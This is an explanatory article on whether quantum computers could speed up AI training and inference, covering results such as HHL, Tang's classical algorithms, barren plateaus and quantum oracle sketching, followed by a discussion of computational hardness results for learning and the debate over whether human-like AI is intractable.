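Theorem search is a useful example because proofs are easy to check. If an AI prover finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a million, amplitude amplification would need only about a thousand rounds. However, each round has to run the entire prover, including its neural network, and the proof checker on quantum hardware. AI provers have also become good by learning patterns in mathematical proofs, which reduces the number of attempts they need. This is a classical algorithm exploiting structure, and it leaves a smaller search for a quantum computer to speed up. If a prover succeeds once in a hundred attempts,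 the possible gain is about tenfold.

Similarly, a particular planning problem might have a hidden symmetry that a quantum algorithm could exploit, but there is no known way to find such symmetries in delivery routes or a robot's possible moves. The hope for training is quantum methods for linear algebra, but their value depends heavily on the form of the data.

The case for a large quantum speedup is clearest in chemistry and materials science. The quantum computer would simulate molecules, while the AI's neural network would still run on ordinary processors at its usual speed. An AI system could request the simulations and learn from the results, as Spiropulu and Neven propose, and better materials might eventually lead to better chips.

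## Quantum computers for training and running AI models

Training a large language model repeats one cycle many times. The computer reads a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and multiplies large matrices to predict each next token. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Running the trained model takes only the matrix multiplications and a random choice of the next token from the predicted probabilities. Quantum hardware could therefore help with the data, the linear algebra, the gradient steps or the sampling. To make the whole process a million times faster, it would have to speed up every part that takes more than a millionth of the current total time.

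A quantum computer can also run an ordinary neural network unchanged, using reversible versions of the usual logical operations. According to *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), the reversible version takes only slightly more steps and somewhat more memory. This gives no speedup, and because quantum steps are slow, the network would run slower than on an ordinary computer.

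### How many examples a quantum learner needs

One hope is that a quantum computer could learn from less data. The standard way to study this is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner sees labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not, drawn at random from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a rule that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. The number of examples it needs depends on the VC dimension d of the set of possible rules, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points into two groups in all eight ways, but they can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Up to a constant factor, the best possible learner needs

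(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples in the worst case.

A quantum example is a superposition of all the labelled examples, in which the squared amplitudes are their probabilities. Measuring it gives one ordinary example, so a quantum learner never needs more examples than an ordinary one. Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, proved that quantum examples reduce the number needed by at most a constant factor if the learner has to succeed for every distribution. The same is true when no rule fits the data perfectly and the learner only has to find one whose error rate is within ε of the best rule's. This takes about (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of the set of rules and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

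The proof uses a distribution that rarely gives useful information. One point, whose label the learner already knows, has probability 1 − 4ε, and d other points share the remaining 4ε. If ε is 0.01 and d is 1,000, an ordinary learner gets a useful example only once in 25 draws. It has to label three quarters of the 1,000 points correctly. Half of its guesses on unseen points will be right, so it needs to see about 500 labels, which takes at least 12,500 examples. A quantum example contains all 1,000 labels, but they have only 4% of the total weight, and Arunachalam and de Wolf showed that the best measurement can't extract enough from them to change how fast the required number of examples grows.

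Quantum examples can help a great deal when the inputs follow a known and convenient distribution. Suppose each input is a string of 1,000 random bits, labeled according to whether an odd number of 1s fall in certain secret positions. An ordinary learner needs about 1,000 examples to find the positions, while a quantum learner can find them from a single quantum example with probability 1/2. The method works much less well when the inputs, like text, are far from uniformly random.

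A quantum learner can also gain if it has the circuit that prepares the quantum examples and can run that circuit backwards. *Provable Advantage in Quantum PAC Learning* (2023) shows that the 1/ε in the formula then falls to about 1/√ε. This saves a factor of ten at an error rate of 1%, but the guarantee also includes a factor of log⁹(1/ε), which is about 900,000 at that rate. If the unspecified constant is 1, the guarantee beats the ordinary bound only for error rates below about 10⁻³⁴, although the algorithm may do better than its guarantee.

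Isogai, Yoshida and Murao (2026) proved in *Advantage of Sample Complexity in Quantum PAC Learning Requires Inverse Access* that the quantum advantage requires running the circuit backwards. A learner that can only run it forwards needs as many queries in the worst case as an ordinary learner needs examples, up to a constant factor. Nobody can reverse the process that produced the world's text. A developer could build a reversible circuit from stored text, but only after collecting that text.

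### The time it takes to load the data

A large training set might contain 10¹³ tokens. If a quantum computer took 10 microseconds to load each token, one pass through the data would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years. The 10 microseconds is illustrative, since the real figure depends on the hardware and its error correction. A thousand machines could finish the pass in just over a day, but ordinary computers can divide up the data in the same way.

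Many quantum algorithms would have to read the data more than once. Grover's algorithm needs about 785,000 rounds to search 10¹² candidate models, and it must test the candidates in each round. If each test used the whole training set, loading the data alone would take about 2.5 million years.

Most proposals avoid this problem by assuming a quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which would hold ordinary data and let a quantum computer read many entries in superposition in one step. A QRAM would need hardware for every stored entry, and Aaronson points out in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* that this hardware must be passive for a comparison with ordinary computers to be fair. If each stored number needed its own processor, those processors could solve some of the same problems just as fast without a quantum computer. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*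 (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection about the ordinary processors that would have to control a QRAM and correct its errors.

### Solving linear equations with the HHL algorithm

Much of the optimism about quantum AI goes back to the HHL algorithm, which Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd introduced in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (2008). The task is to find a list of numbers x that satisfies Ax = b, where A is a matrix and b is a known list. Fitting a straight line or a simple classifier to data amounts to solving such equations.

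A small example is the pair of equations ¾x₁ + ¼x₂ = 1 and ¼x₁ + ¾x₂ = 0. Their matrix leaves vectors in the direction (1, 1) unchanged and halves those in the direction (1, −1). These directions are its eigenvectors, and the factors 1 and ½ are its eigenvalues. The right-hand side, (1, 0), is the sum of (½, ½) and (½, −½). Dividing each part by its eigenvalue gives the solution, (½, ½) + (1, −1) = (1.5, −0.5). HHL does the same division on the amplitudes of a quantum state.

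1. Prepare a quantum state whose amplitudes are the entries of b.
2. Simulate a quantum system whose energies are the eigenvalues of A. Using the quantum Fourier transform, as in Shor's algorithm, write the matching eigenvalue next to each part of b.
3. Rotate an extra qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to 1 divided by the eigenvalue. In the example, the amplitude can be ½ for the first part and 1 for the second.
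4. Erase the eigenvalues by running step 2 backwards, and measure the extra qubit. If the result is 1, which happens 62.5% of the time here, the amplitudes of the remaining state are in the ratio 1.5 to −0.5, as in the solution. Otherwise, start again.
5. Measure some feature of the solution.

For N equations, the solution fits into about log₂N qubits, or 40 qubits for a trillion equations. Aaronson gives the running time of HHL with later improvements as roughly log N × κs/ε, where s is the number of non-zero entries in each row of A, ε is the permitted error, and κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A good ordinary method for a large class of matrices takes about Ns√κ × log(1/ε) steps. Ignoring constant factors, a trillion equations with ten non-zero entries per row, a condition number of 100 and a permitted error of 0.01 would take about 4 million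 quantum steps or 5 × 10¹⁴ ordinary ones, about a hundred million times as many.

Aaronson lists four conditions for getting this speedup.

- **Loading:** the computer must be able to prepare the state for b quickly. Even with a QRAM, this is difficult if a few entries are much larger than the rest, unless the memory also stores partial sums of their squares.
- **Sparsity:** A needs few non-zero entries per row and quick access to them, or some other structure that makes step 2 fast.
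- **Conditioning:** κ must not grow as a power of N. Tomašev and colleagues note that poorly conditioned matrices are common in machine learning.
- **Readout:** the user must need only a summary of the solution, such as an average. Reading any particular entry generally takes about N runs.

In the example with a trillion equations, the matrix A has 10¹³ non-zero entries. If the computer has to write them into a QRAM first, at one step each, the ratio falls from a hundred million to about 50. Slower quantum steps could easily remove the remaining advantage. The advantage is larger when a short formula generates the matrix, because there is little to load. Aaronson describes a proposal of this kind for calculating how radio waves scatter off smooth objects, but its developers couldn't rule out an equally fast method for ordinary computers.

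Harrow and colleagues showed that any quantum computation can be written as a set of equations suited to HHL. So if quantum computers have an exponential advantage on any problem, HHL must have one on some equations, but those equations are artificial. In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of a specific problem where quantum linear algebra gives an exponential speedup from start to finish. Two of the three work at Google DeepMind and the other at Google Quantum AI, so they have no obvious reason to play down such a speedup.

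### Tang's classical algorithms

A quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers from a large table of their preferences was one of the best-known examples of an apparent exponential speedup in quantum machine learning. In 2018 Ewin Tang eliminated that exponential advantage by finding an algorithm for ordinary computers whose running time also grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size.

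The quantum algorithm needed a memory, called a QRAM, that could quickly turn lists of numbers into quantum states. Such a memory typically stores partial sums of the numbers' squares, and an ordinary computer can use the same sums to pick entries at random, with probabilities proportional to their squares. The post *a setback for quantum machine learning* (2021) explains that this sampling is the ordinary counterpart of reading a QRAM.

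Estimating an inner product, which measures how similar two lists are, shows why sampling works. Take u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6), whose inner product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. An ordinary computer picks the first position with probability 0.36 or the second with probability 0.64, then divides v's entry at that position by u's. The result is 1.333 or 0.75, with a probability-weighted average of 0.96. For lists whose squared entries sum to 1, an error of ε takes about 1/ε² samples, however many entries the lists have. An error of 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 samples, compared with about 100 steps for a quantum algorithm, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the quantum advantage is quadratic. Before Tang's work, Aaronson had used this argument against a claimed exponential speedup for sorting data into clusters.

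Tang and others extended the approach to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and to other tasks where a few patterns account for most of the data. The running time of the early versions grew with high powers of the number of patterns and the required accuracy, so a quantum computer might still be faster in practice. The approach does not work for all the sparse equations that HHL can solve. It also fails for principal component analysis when the data arrive as quantum states, because an ordinary computer can't sample from them in the same way. Sevilla noted in *Quantum Computing* that enthusiasm for quantum machine learning had waned after these results.

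### Gradient steps

The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how the error responds to each weight. In 2005 Stephen Jordan found a quantum algorithm that estimates a function's gradient from a single query. An ordinary computer that can only evaluate the function needs about one query per variable, or a trillion for a network with a trillion weights. Developers instead use backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers and finds all the slopes with a few times the computation needed to run the network once. A quantum algorithm could reduce that computation by at most the same small factor.

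A quantum computer might instead reduce the number of steps. In 2020 Ankit Garg, Robin Kothari, Praneeth Netrapalli and Suhail Sherif proved that this is impossible in one standard setting. They considered convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl and have no false valleys. Suppose the slope is never steeper than G, the search starts within a distance R of the lowest point, and the goal is to get within ε of the lowest value. Gradient descent, the basic method of repeatedly moving downhill, needs about

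(GR/ε)²

gradient queries, however many variables there are. When there are enough variables, no quantum algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every such function. If GR/ε is 1,000, both kinds of computer need on the order of a million queries.

The functions in the proof contain a sequence of hidden directions, and the gradient reveals each one only after the algorithm has found those before it. A quantum computer can query many points at once, but almost all of them give the same answer, so it still has to find the directions one at a time. The limit may not hold for functions with more helpful structure. Garg and colleagues found one such family, for which a quantum computer needs only about GR/ε queries. A follow-up paper proved similar limits for smoother functions, on which ordinary methods are faster.

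The error of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, so these theorems don't directly limit AI training. They do show that no quantum method can speed up every optimisation problem in which the algorithm has access only to gradients, because some of those problems are convex. A quantum method that trains neural networks faster would have to use some property specific to them, and nobody has identified one that gives a large speedup.

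### Quantum neural networks and barren plateaus

Some researchers replace the neural network itself with a quantum circuit, whose gates have adjustable angles that serve as weights. A quantum computer runs the circuit and measures the result many times, and an ordinary computer uses the measurements to adjust the angles. Such circuits can be short enough for today's machines. Their states have exponentially many amplitudes, which suggests that they might represent patterns an ordinary network can't.

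In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues found that large random circuits of this kind are very hard to train. Almost everywhere, the slopes shrink exponentially with the number of qubits, producing a flat training landscape that researchers call a barren plateau. In a typical case the slope is about 2^(−n/2) for n qubits, or about one billionth for 60 qubits. Because each measurement is random, detecting such a small slope takes about 10¹⁸ runs. At a million runs a second, measuring one slope would take more than 30,000 years, and training would require measuring many.

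More restricted circuits can avoid the problem. Quantum convolutional networks, for example, combine neighbouring qubits in layers and discard some after each layer, and their slopes shrink only polynomially. But Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that the designs known to avoid barren plateaus often do so by confining the relevant part of the calculation to a much smaller space. An ordinary computer can then keep track of that space, sometimes after a quantum computer has made initial measurements. Tomašev and colleagues report that an ordinary computer can do this for quantum convolutional networks, given suitable measurements of the input data.

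This is only a pattern in the known designs, and a quantum circuit can be both trainable and hard to simulate. In 2025 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues constructed circuits that a quantum computer can train efficiently but that, under standard assumptions, an ordinary computer can't sample from. They demonstrated the approach on a 68-qubit processor. The circuits learned distributions chosen for the purpose. Tomašev and colleagues see a substantial gap between this work and practical applications.

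### Quantum transformers and sampling

Today's language models are transformers, whose central operation, attention, compares each token in a text with the others to determine which ones matter for interpreting that token. A million-token text requires about 10¹² comparisons in each layer, or half as many if each token is compared only with earlier ones. Researchers have proposed several quantum versions of attention.

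Yeqi Gao and colleagues (2023) used Grover's algorithm to find which tokens in a text are important to each token. They assumed that each token has at most k important ones, and that a quantum computer can query the text in superposition. The number of comparisons per token then falls from n, the number of tokens in the text, to about √(nk). For a million tokens with 100 important ones each, that is a hundredfold reduction, from a million comparisons to 10,000, before allowing for slower quantum steps. This is a mathematical result about an idealised machine. Ordinary programs can also exploit the fact that few tokens matter, by grouping similar tokens and comparing only within groups, so a million comparisons may be the wrong baseline.

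Naixu Guo and colleagues (2024) designed quantum versions of the main parts of a transformer, including attention and the layers that follow it. They assumed the quantum computer already has fast access to the trained weights in a suitable form. Their algorithm encodes the transformer's output in the amplitudes of a quantum state, which the user measures to get a prediction. They analysed the running time mathematically and used open-source language models to estimate some of the quantities that affect it, but did not run a language model on quantum hardware.

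The assumption about the weights matters because loading a trillion of them at 10 microseconds each would take about four months. A QRAM would need to load them only once, but a computer without one might have to reload them for every token it generated. Attention also involves nonlinear functions, while quantum gates act linearly on amplitudes. Guo and colleagues approximate these functions with extra quantum operations, which add to the running time.

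El Amine Cherrat, Iordanis Kerenidis and colleagues designed smaller quantum transformers for images and ran them on quantum hardware. In simulations on small sets of medical images, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better, with fewer adjustable parameters. The hardware experiments used up to six qubits, which an ordinary laptop can simulate by tracking 64 amplitudes. These experiments showed that the design works on a real machine but gave no evidence of a speedup.

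Choosing the next token from the predicted probabilities takes almost no time on an ordinary computer, so quantum sampling has little to offer. It could help more when an AI needs the average result of many random trials. For example, to estimate how often a game-playing program wins to within 0.1 percentage points, an ordinary computer has to play on the order of a million games. Amplitude estimation, a relative of amplitude amplification, needs on the order of a thousand rounds, but each round has to run the game and the program's neural network on the quantum machine. Tomašev and colleagues point out that games also avoid much of the loading problem, because the rules can be short even when play is long.

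### Claims of exponential advantage in learning

Some quantum learners have a proven exponential advantage, usually on tasks that researchers designed to show it. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes an influential example from 2021 based on the discrete logarithm, a problem that Shor's algorithm can solve. The first six powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7. If the first three remainders are labelled positive and the last three negative, the labels follow the exponents but look irregular when the remainders are in numerical order. With a large enough prime in place of 7, no efficient ordinary learner can do much better than guessing, provided discrete logarithms are hard for ordinary computers. A quantum learner can classify new numbers accurately, and the proof accounts for the randomness of quantum measurements. It is not known whether any natural data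 have such a pattern.

*Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems* (2026) notes that proven advantages in learning are still fairly rare and that many depend on cryptographic assumptions like this one. Those assumptions could be false, as several other hardness conjectures turned out to be in October 2026.

The advantages are better established when the data are quantum states that reach the quantum computer unmeasured. To learn some properties of an unknown quantum system, a learner that can store and process several copies together needs exponentially fewer copies than one that must measure each copy separately. The proofs rely on how much information measurements can provide, so more ordinary computing power would not close the gap. Researchers have demonstrated the effect in small experiments. It could be useful for sensors or physics experiments,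 but text and photographs don't arrive as quantum states. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that the first practical benefit to AI will instead come from using quantum simulations to supply training data for ordinary AI models, as Spiropulu and Neven propose.

#### Exponentially less memory for ordinary data

Zhao and colleagues proved in April 2026 that a small quantum computer can classify ordinary (non-quantum) data, reduce its dimensions and solve linear equations with exponentially less memory than any ordinary computer that uses a similar number of samples. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, needs no QRAM.

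The quantum computer reads one random sample at a time. In the simplest case, each sample consists of an address and a yes-or-no value. If the value is yes, the computer rotates the phase of that address's amplitude by a small angle. It discards each sample after using it. After many samples, each address has come up about equally often, and the small rotations add up to a half turn for every address with a yes. This flips the sign of those amplitudes, as one query to the full data set would. An algorithm that makes Q queries to N addresses with a total error of ε needs about NQ²/ε samples. With a million addresses, ten queries and an error of 0.1, that is about a billion samples.

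Zhao and colleagues then use quantum linear algebra to find the classifier, and a series of random measurements to extract a compact description of it, which an ordinary computer can use to label new items. For items with D features, the quantum computer needs a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D. An ordinary machine needs more memory than D^0.99 to solve the same task from a similar number of samples. The proof doesn't depend on any conjecture about which problems are hard, so it would hold even if ordinary computers could solve every problem in BQP in polynomial time.

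This is an impressive theorem, but the advantage it proves is mainly in memory. The quantum computer still has to read all the data, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice. AI developers usually have enough memory, since 10¹³ tokens at four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The quantum computer also has a proven advantage in time and samples when the data keep changing, but again only over machines with too little memory.

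The tests on real data were simulations on ordinary computers. Using data on movie reviews and gene activity in blood cells, Zhao and colleagues estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace ten thousand to a million times as many units of ordinary memory. They compared the method with general-purpose algorithms, but not yet with programs tuned to each data set, which they left for later work.

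Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, tested the method on a simulated task in which the program had to match DNA sequences that came from the same parent sequence. With 8,192 samples, about half the number of short segments in the data, it was right 99% of the time. But even a smaller version with nine qubits and 1,024 samples needed a circuit of about 398,000 two-qubit gates after optimisation. The machines of December 2025 could run computations with thousands of such gates, according to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025).

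Markidis prepared the circuits in advance because current quantum computers generally can't take in new data during a calculation. An ordinary computer therefore has to store both the circuit and a summary of the samples, so the proven memory advantage no longer applies. To keep that advantage, a quantum computer would have to preserve its state while the entire stream of data arrived. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) uses similar phase rotations for a different streaming problem, in which requests for information arrive mixed in with the data. The quantum computer has to keep a state ready for the next request while it builds new states.

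Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a language model might one day have a quantum module with fewer than 300 logical qubits that records every input the model ever receives. The user could ask only certain kinds of question, and only a limited number of them, because measuring the stored state uses it up. The module could extend the model's memory but would not speed up its computation.

| Task | Main assumption | Evidence for the quantum method |
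|---|---|---|
| Classifying numbers by their discrete logarithms | Discrete logarithms are hard for ordinary computers | Proof |
| Learning properties of unknown quantum systems | The states arrive unmeasured | Proof and small hardware experiments |
| Learning and sampling specially chosen distributions | Ordinary computers can't sample from them efficiently | Proof and a 68-qubit experiment |
| Classifying ordinary data with little memory | The rival has too little memory for the data | Proof, with simulations on real data |
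| Attention with few important tokens | Fast quantum access to the text | Mathematical analysis |
| Transformer inference | Fast quantum access to the trained weights | Mathematical analysis and estimates from existing models |
| Classifying medical images with quantum transformers | Results on small images carry over to larger ones | Simulations and six-qubit experiments |

### How to check a claimed speedup

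Suppose a company announces that its quantum computer can train a model with a trillion weights using only 40 logical qubits, in time that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. The first thing to check is whether that time includes loading the data. A fair measurement starts with the data on an ordinary disk and includes every step needed to load them into the quantum computer. If the computer has to read each item even once, the total time can't grow with the logarithm of the number of items. A company that assumes a QRAM should include the time to fill it and the cost of the hardware.

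A fair comparison gives the classical algorithm the same advantages as the quantum one. If the quantum algorithm starts with data arranged for quick loading, the classical algorithm should be allowed to sample from the same arrangement, as in Tang's work. If the quantum algorithm works only on sparse or well-conditioned data, or gives only an approximate answer, it should be compared with the best classical method for that narrower task. Older comparisons may also be out of date, because AI systems are now finding faster classical algorithms.

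Finally, the company has to read out the result. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, enough to encode all the weights, but a measurement returns only 40 bits. Reading out the full model would take about a trillion runs, or more than thirty years at a thousand runs a second. The claim is more plausible if the company needs only a few predictions or a single average, as long as the quantum computer doesn't have to repeat the whole training for each one.

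## What hardness results for learning do and do not show

Faster hardware would do little for AI if no machine could learn the necessary skills in a feasible time. A group of cognitive scientists claims to have proved this for human-like AI, and much older theorems show that even tiny neural networks are hard to train. Companies nevertheless train enormous networks every day, because the theorems, though correct, apply only under conditions that rarely all hold in AI development.

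The meaning of a hardness theorem for learning depends on which data the learner must handle, what form its answer must take, how accurate the answer must be, and which conjecture the proof needs. The usual requirements are strict. In PAC learning, as Hirahara and Nanashima (2021) explain, the learner must succeed for every rule that a polynomial-size circuit can compute and for every distribution of examples. Failure on a single combination of rule and distribution is enough to make learning "hard" in this sense.

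These theorems are about computing time, not the amount of data. The VC dimension determines how many examples a learner needs, but *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that the simplest way to learn from only that many examples is to check every possible rule.

### Blum and Rivest's three-node network

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network with only three nodes is NP-complete. The nodes are two hidden units, which can take any number of inputs, and an output unit. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the output is "yes" only if both hidden units are on. The task is to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds gives the right output for every example on a list.

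The proof encodes another NP-complete problem as training data. The problem is to split people into two teams so that no group on a given list is entirely on one team. This is NP-complete if the groups have three members, but pairs are enough to show the idea. With people A, B and C and the groups {A, B} and {B, C}, the solution is to put A and C on one team and B on the other. Each training example has one input per person. The correct output is "yes" when all inputs are off or when only the inputs for a listed group are on, and "no" when only one person's input is on.

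If a network fits these examples, each person alone must switch off at least one hidden unit, and that unit determines the person's team. Each unit adds up its inputs and is on when there are none, so if every member of a group switches off the same unit alone, the whole group together also switches it off. The network would then output "no" for that group, which contradicts the data. So no listed group is entirely on one team, and anyone who can train the network can solve the team problem.

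The hardness result depends on the network's fixed size. If the list also includes {A, C}, there is no valid split, and no three-node network fits the data. A network with one hidden unit per person fits easily. Each unit gets a weight of −1 for its own person, a large positive weight for everyone else and a threshold of −½. A person alone switches off their own unit, while any group of two or more leaves all the units on. For a thousand people this takes a million weights, which a program can write down without any search. Developers also use a larger network when theirs is too small for their data.

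The training examples are also worst cases, because they encode the hardest team problems. Nobody has shown that fitting a model to photographs or sentences involves solving a problem of this kind.

The theorem's third condition is that the network must fit the data exactly. Developers accept some errors, but that alone would not remove the difficulty. In 2008 Subhash Khot and Rishi Saket showed that, in the worst case, it is hard to find a network of this type that does even slightly better than guessing, even with a fixed number of extra hidden units. Easier data and much larger networks therefore explain more of the practical success than the tolerance for errors does.

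It also helps if the learner can give its answer in another form. Each hidden unit divides the space of inputs in two, so the network in the proof describes an intersection of two "halfspaces". In March 2026, Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, gave the first algorithm that learns such intersections from any distribution in less than exponential time. For any yes-or-no combination of k halfspaces with n inputs, it takes

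2^(√n × (log n)^O(k))

steps, which is still far from polynomial. Restricting the network can do more. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) deals with networks that add up the outputs of standard units, called ReLUs, with positive weights only.

### Hardness based on cryptography

Results based on cryptography are stronger because they apply to learners that can use any form of rule. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant published the classic ones in 1989. A toy version of the RSA encryption system illustrates their idea. It encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 8, 27, 31 and 26. Each result is labelled by whether the original number was even or odd. Anyone can produce as many labelled examples as they like, since the encryption recipe is public. A learner that could predict the label of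 a new encrypted number would be reading part of a secret message. With a real key of hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to do that efficiently on an ordinary computer.

The correct rule is nevertheless short. In the toy version, the owner of the secret key raises the encrypted number to the seventh power and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which turns 8 back into 2. Kearns and Valiant showed that a neural network with only a few layers can do this kind of decryption if its inputs include some powers computed in advance. A small network can thus represent a rule that no efficient learner can find. This is a real limit on learning from examples, but it concerns encrypted data, and people can't learn to predict those labels either.

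A hardness result based on factoring does not limit quantum learners, because they can use Shor's algorithm to factor the public number, recover the secret key and compute every label.

A different problem, learning with errors, seems to be hard for quantum computers too. The learner has to find a secret list of numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. If the secret is (3, 5) and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17, one example might be the list (2, 4) with the value 10. Here 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9, and a random error of 1 makes it 10. Without errors, two equations would usually be enough to find this secret. With hundreds of unknowns, the standard method of combining equations also combines their errors, which become too large to recover the secret.

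In 2005 Oded Regev proved that solving random examples of learning with errors would give a fast quantum algorithm for the worst cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. This is unusual, since a problem's being hard in the worst case doesn't normally imply that random examples of it are hard. In 2019 Srinivasan Arunachalam, Alex Grilo and Aarthi Sundaram used learning with errors to show that a quantum computer can't learn all small two-layer threshold networks in polynomial time unless it can also solve that problem.

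The difficulty again depends on the form of the data. A quantum computer can find the secret efficiently if the learner gets a superposition of all the noisy equations, but preparing that superposition normally requires knowing the secret.

The hardness of lattice problems is a conjecture, but one proposed quantum attack failed in the summer. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) reported a computer-checked proof by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry about an algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, whose solution could help solve lattice problems. The proof shows that the algorithm needs at least 2^(n/9) steps once its chance of success is taken into account. At n = 900 that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, though the proof doesn't cover other algorithms.

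Some limits can be proved without a conjecture because they apply only to learners with restricted access to the data. A statistical-query learner, for example, sees only approximate averages over the data. Training on large batches is broadly similar. Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, proved that statistical-query learners can't efficiently learn intersections of halfspaces if the number of halfspaces grows with the size of the problem, however slowly. The proof uses data that lie in thin parallel layers ("parallel pancakes") along one hidden direction and look like random noise from every other angle.

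| Hard task | What the result rests on | Does it bind quantum learners? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a three-node network exactly | P ≠ NP | Yes, if BQP does not contain NP |
| Predicting the labels of RSA-encrypted numbers | RSA is hard to break | No |
| Learning two-layer threshold networks | Learning with errors is hard for quantum computers | Yes |
| Learning growing intersections of halfspaces from averages | No conjecture | Yes, if they see only the averages |

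### What the fall of ETH changes for learning theory

Blum and Rivest's theorem didn't use ETH, so it stands. The cryptographic results rely on other assumptions. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2016) shows that rules of the form "these conditions hold, or those, or those" are hard to learn, assuming that no polynomial-time algorithm can handle certain random satisfiability problems. The October algorithms don't contradict that assumption, because they take far more than polynomial time.

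Only the finer-grained results are in doubt. For instance, learning theorists had used a randomised version of ETH to show that learning small decision trees takes slightly more than polynomial time if the learner must output a rule of the form "these conditions, or those". The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) can't always replace ETH in such arguments, because the margins over polynomial time are too small.

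Suppose a translation turns a formula of length L into a learning problem with N = 2^(L/log L) examples. A learner that takes N³ steps would then solve satisfiability in 2^(3L/log L) steps. ETH ruled out an algorithm this fast, but SH doesn't, because the exponent is smaller than L by only a logarithmic factor. The October algorithms are slower than this, and nobody has found such a learner, but the proof that none can exist depended on ETH and no longer holds.

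Xiaoyu Li took up the problem three days after the announcement, in a paper titled *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?* As Brunner and colleagues describe it, Li proposes a separate hypothesis for each constant c above zero: no randomised algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in

2^(L/(log L)^c)

steps. The October algorithms need about 2^(L/√(log L)) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, so the hypothesis is false for c below ½ and open for c of ½ or more. With c = ¾ it would rule out the fast learner in the example. A larger c makes the hypothesis safer, but it also rules out fewer algorithms.

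### The argument that human-like AI is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim. In its thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. She draws situations paired with behaviours from a distribution D and has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves like a human.

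The standard for success is very low. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time. The program only has to beat random choice by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex, such as 1/n² for situations that take n bits to describe. Dr. Ingenia's method is even allowed to fail on most attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

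The hardness argument compares AI-by-Learning with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the data are strings of bits with yes-or-no labels. Either some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label, or no such program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve this problem.

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to k, and run the learning method on samples.
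2. Test the program it produces on new samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it does not.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, assuming that no efficient randomised algorithm solves NP-complete problems. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is also intractable. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that present systems are "decoys" whose apparent likeness disappears under rigorous testing. They think the same holds for single capacities such as language or reasoning.

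#### Guerzhoy's objection

The conclusion depends on step 1. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works for human behaviour, but the proof applies her method to whatever distribution comes with the Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof uses D for both distributions. If D means human behaviour, nobody has shown that the method would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If D can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from, the proof works, but it shows only that some simple functions are unlearnable, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

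Nothing in the mathematics refers to humans, so the same proof would imply that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, which programs have done well since 2012. It would even apply to learning whether an image is darker or brighter than average grey. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability in general is NP-complete. The particular problem might be easy because it has only two variables in each condition.

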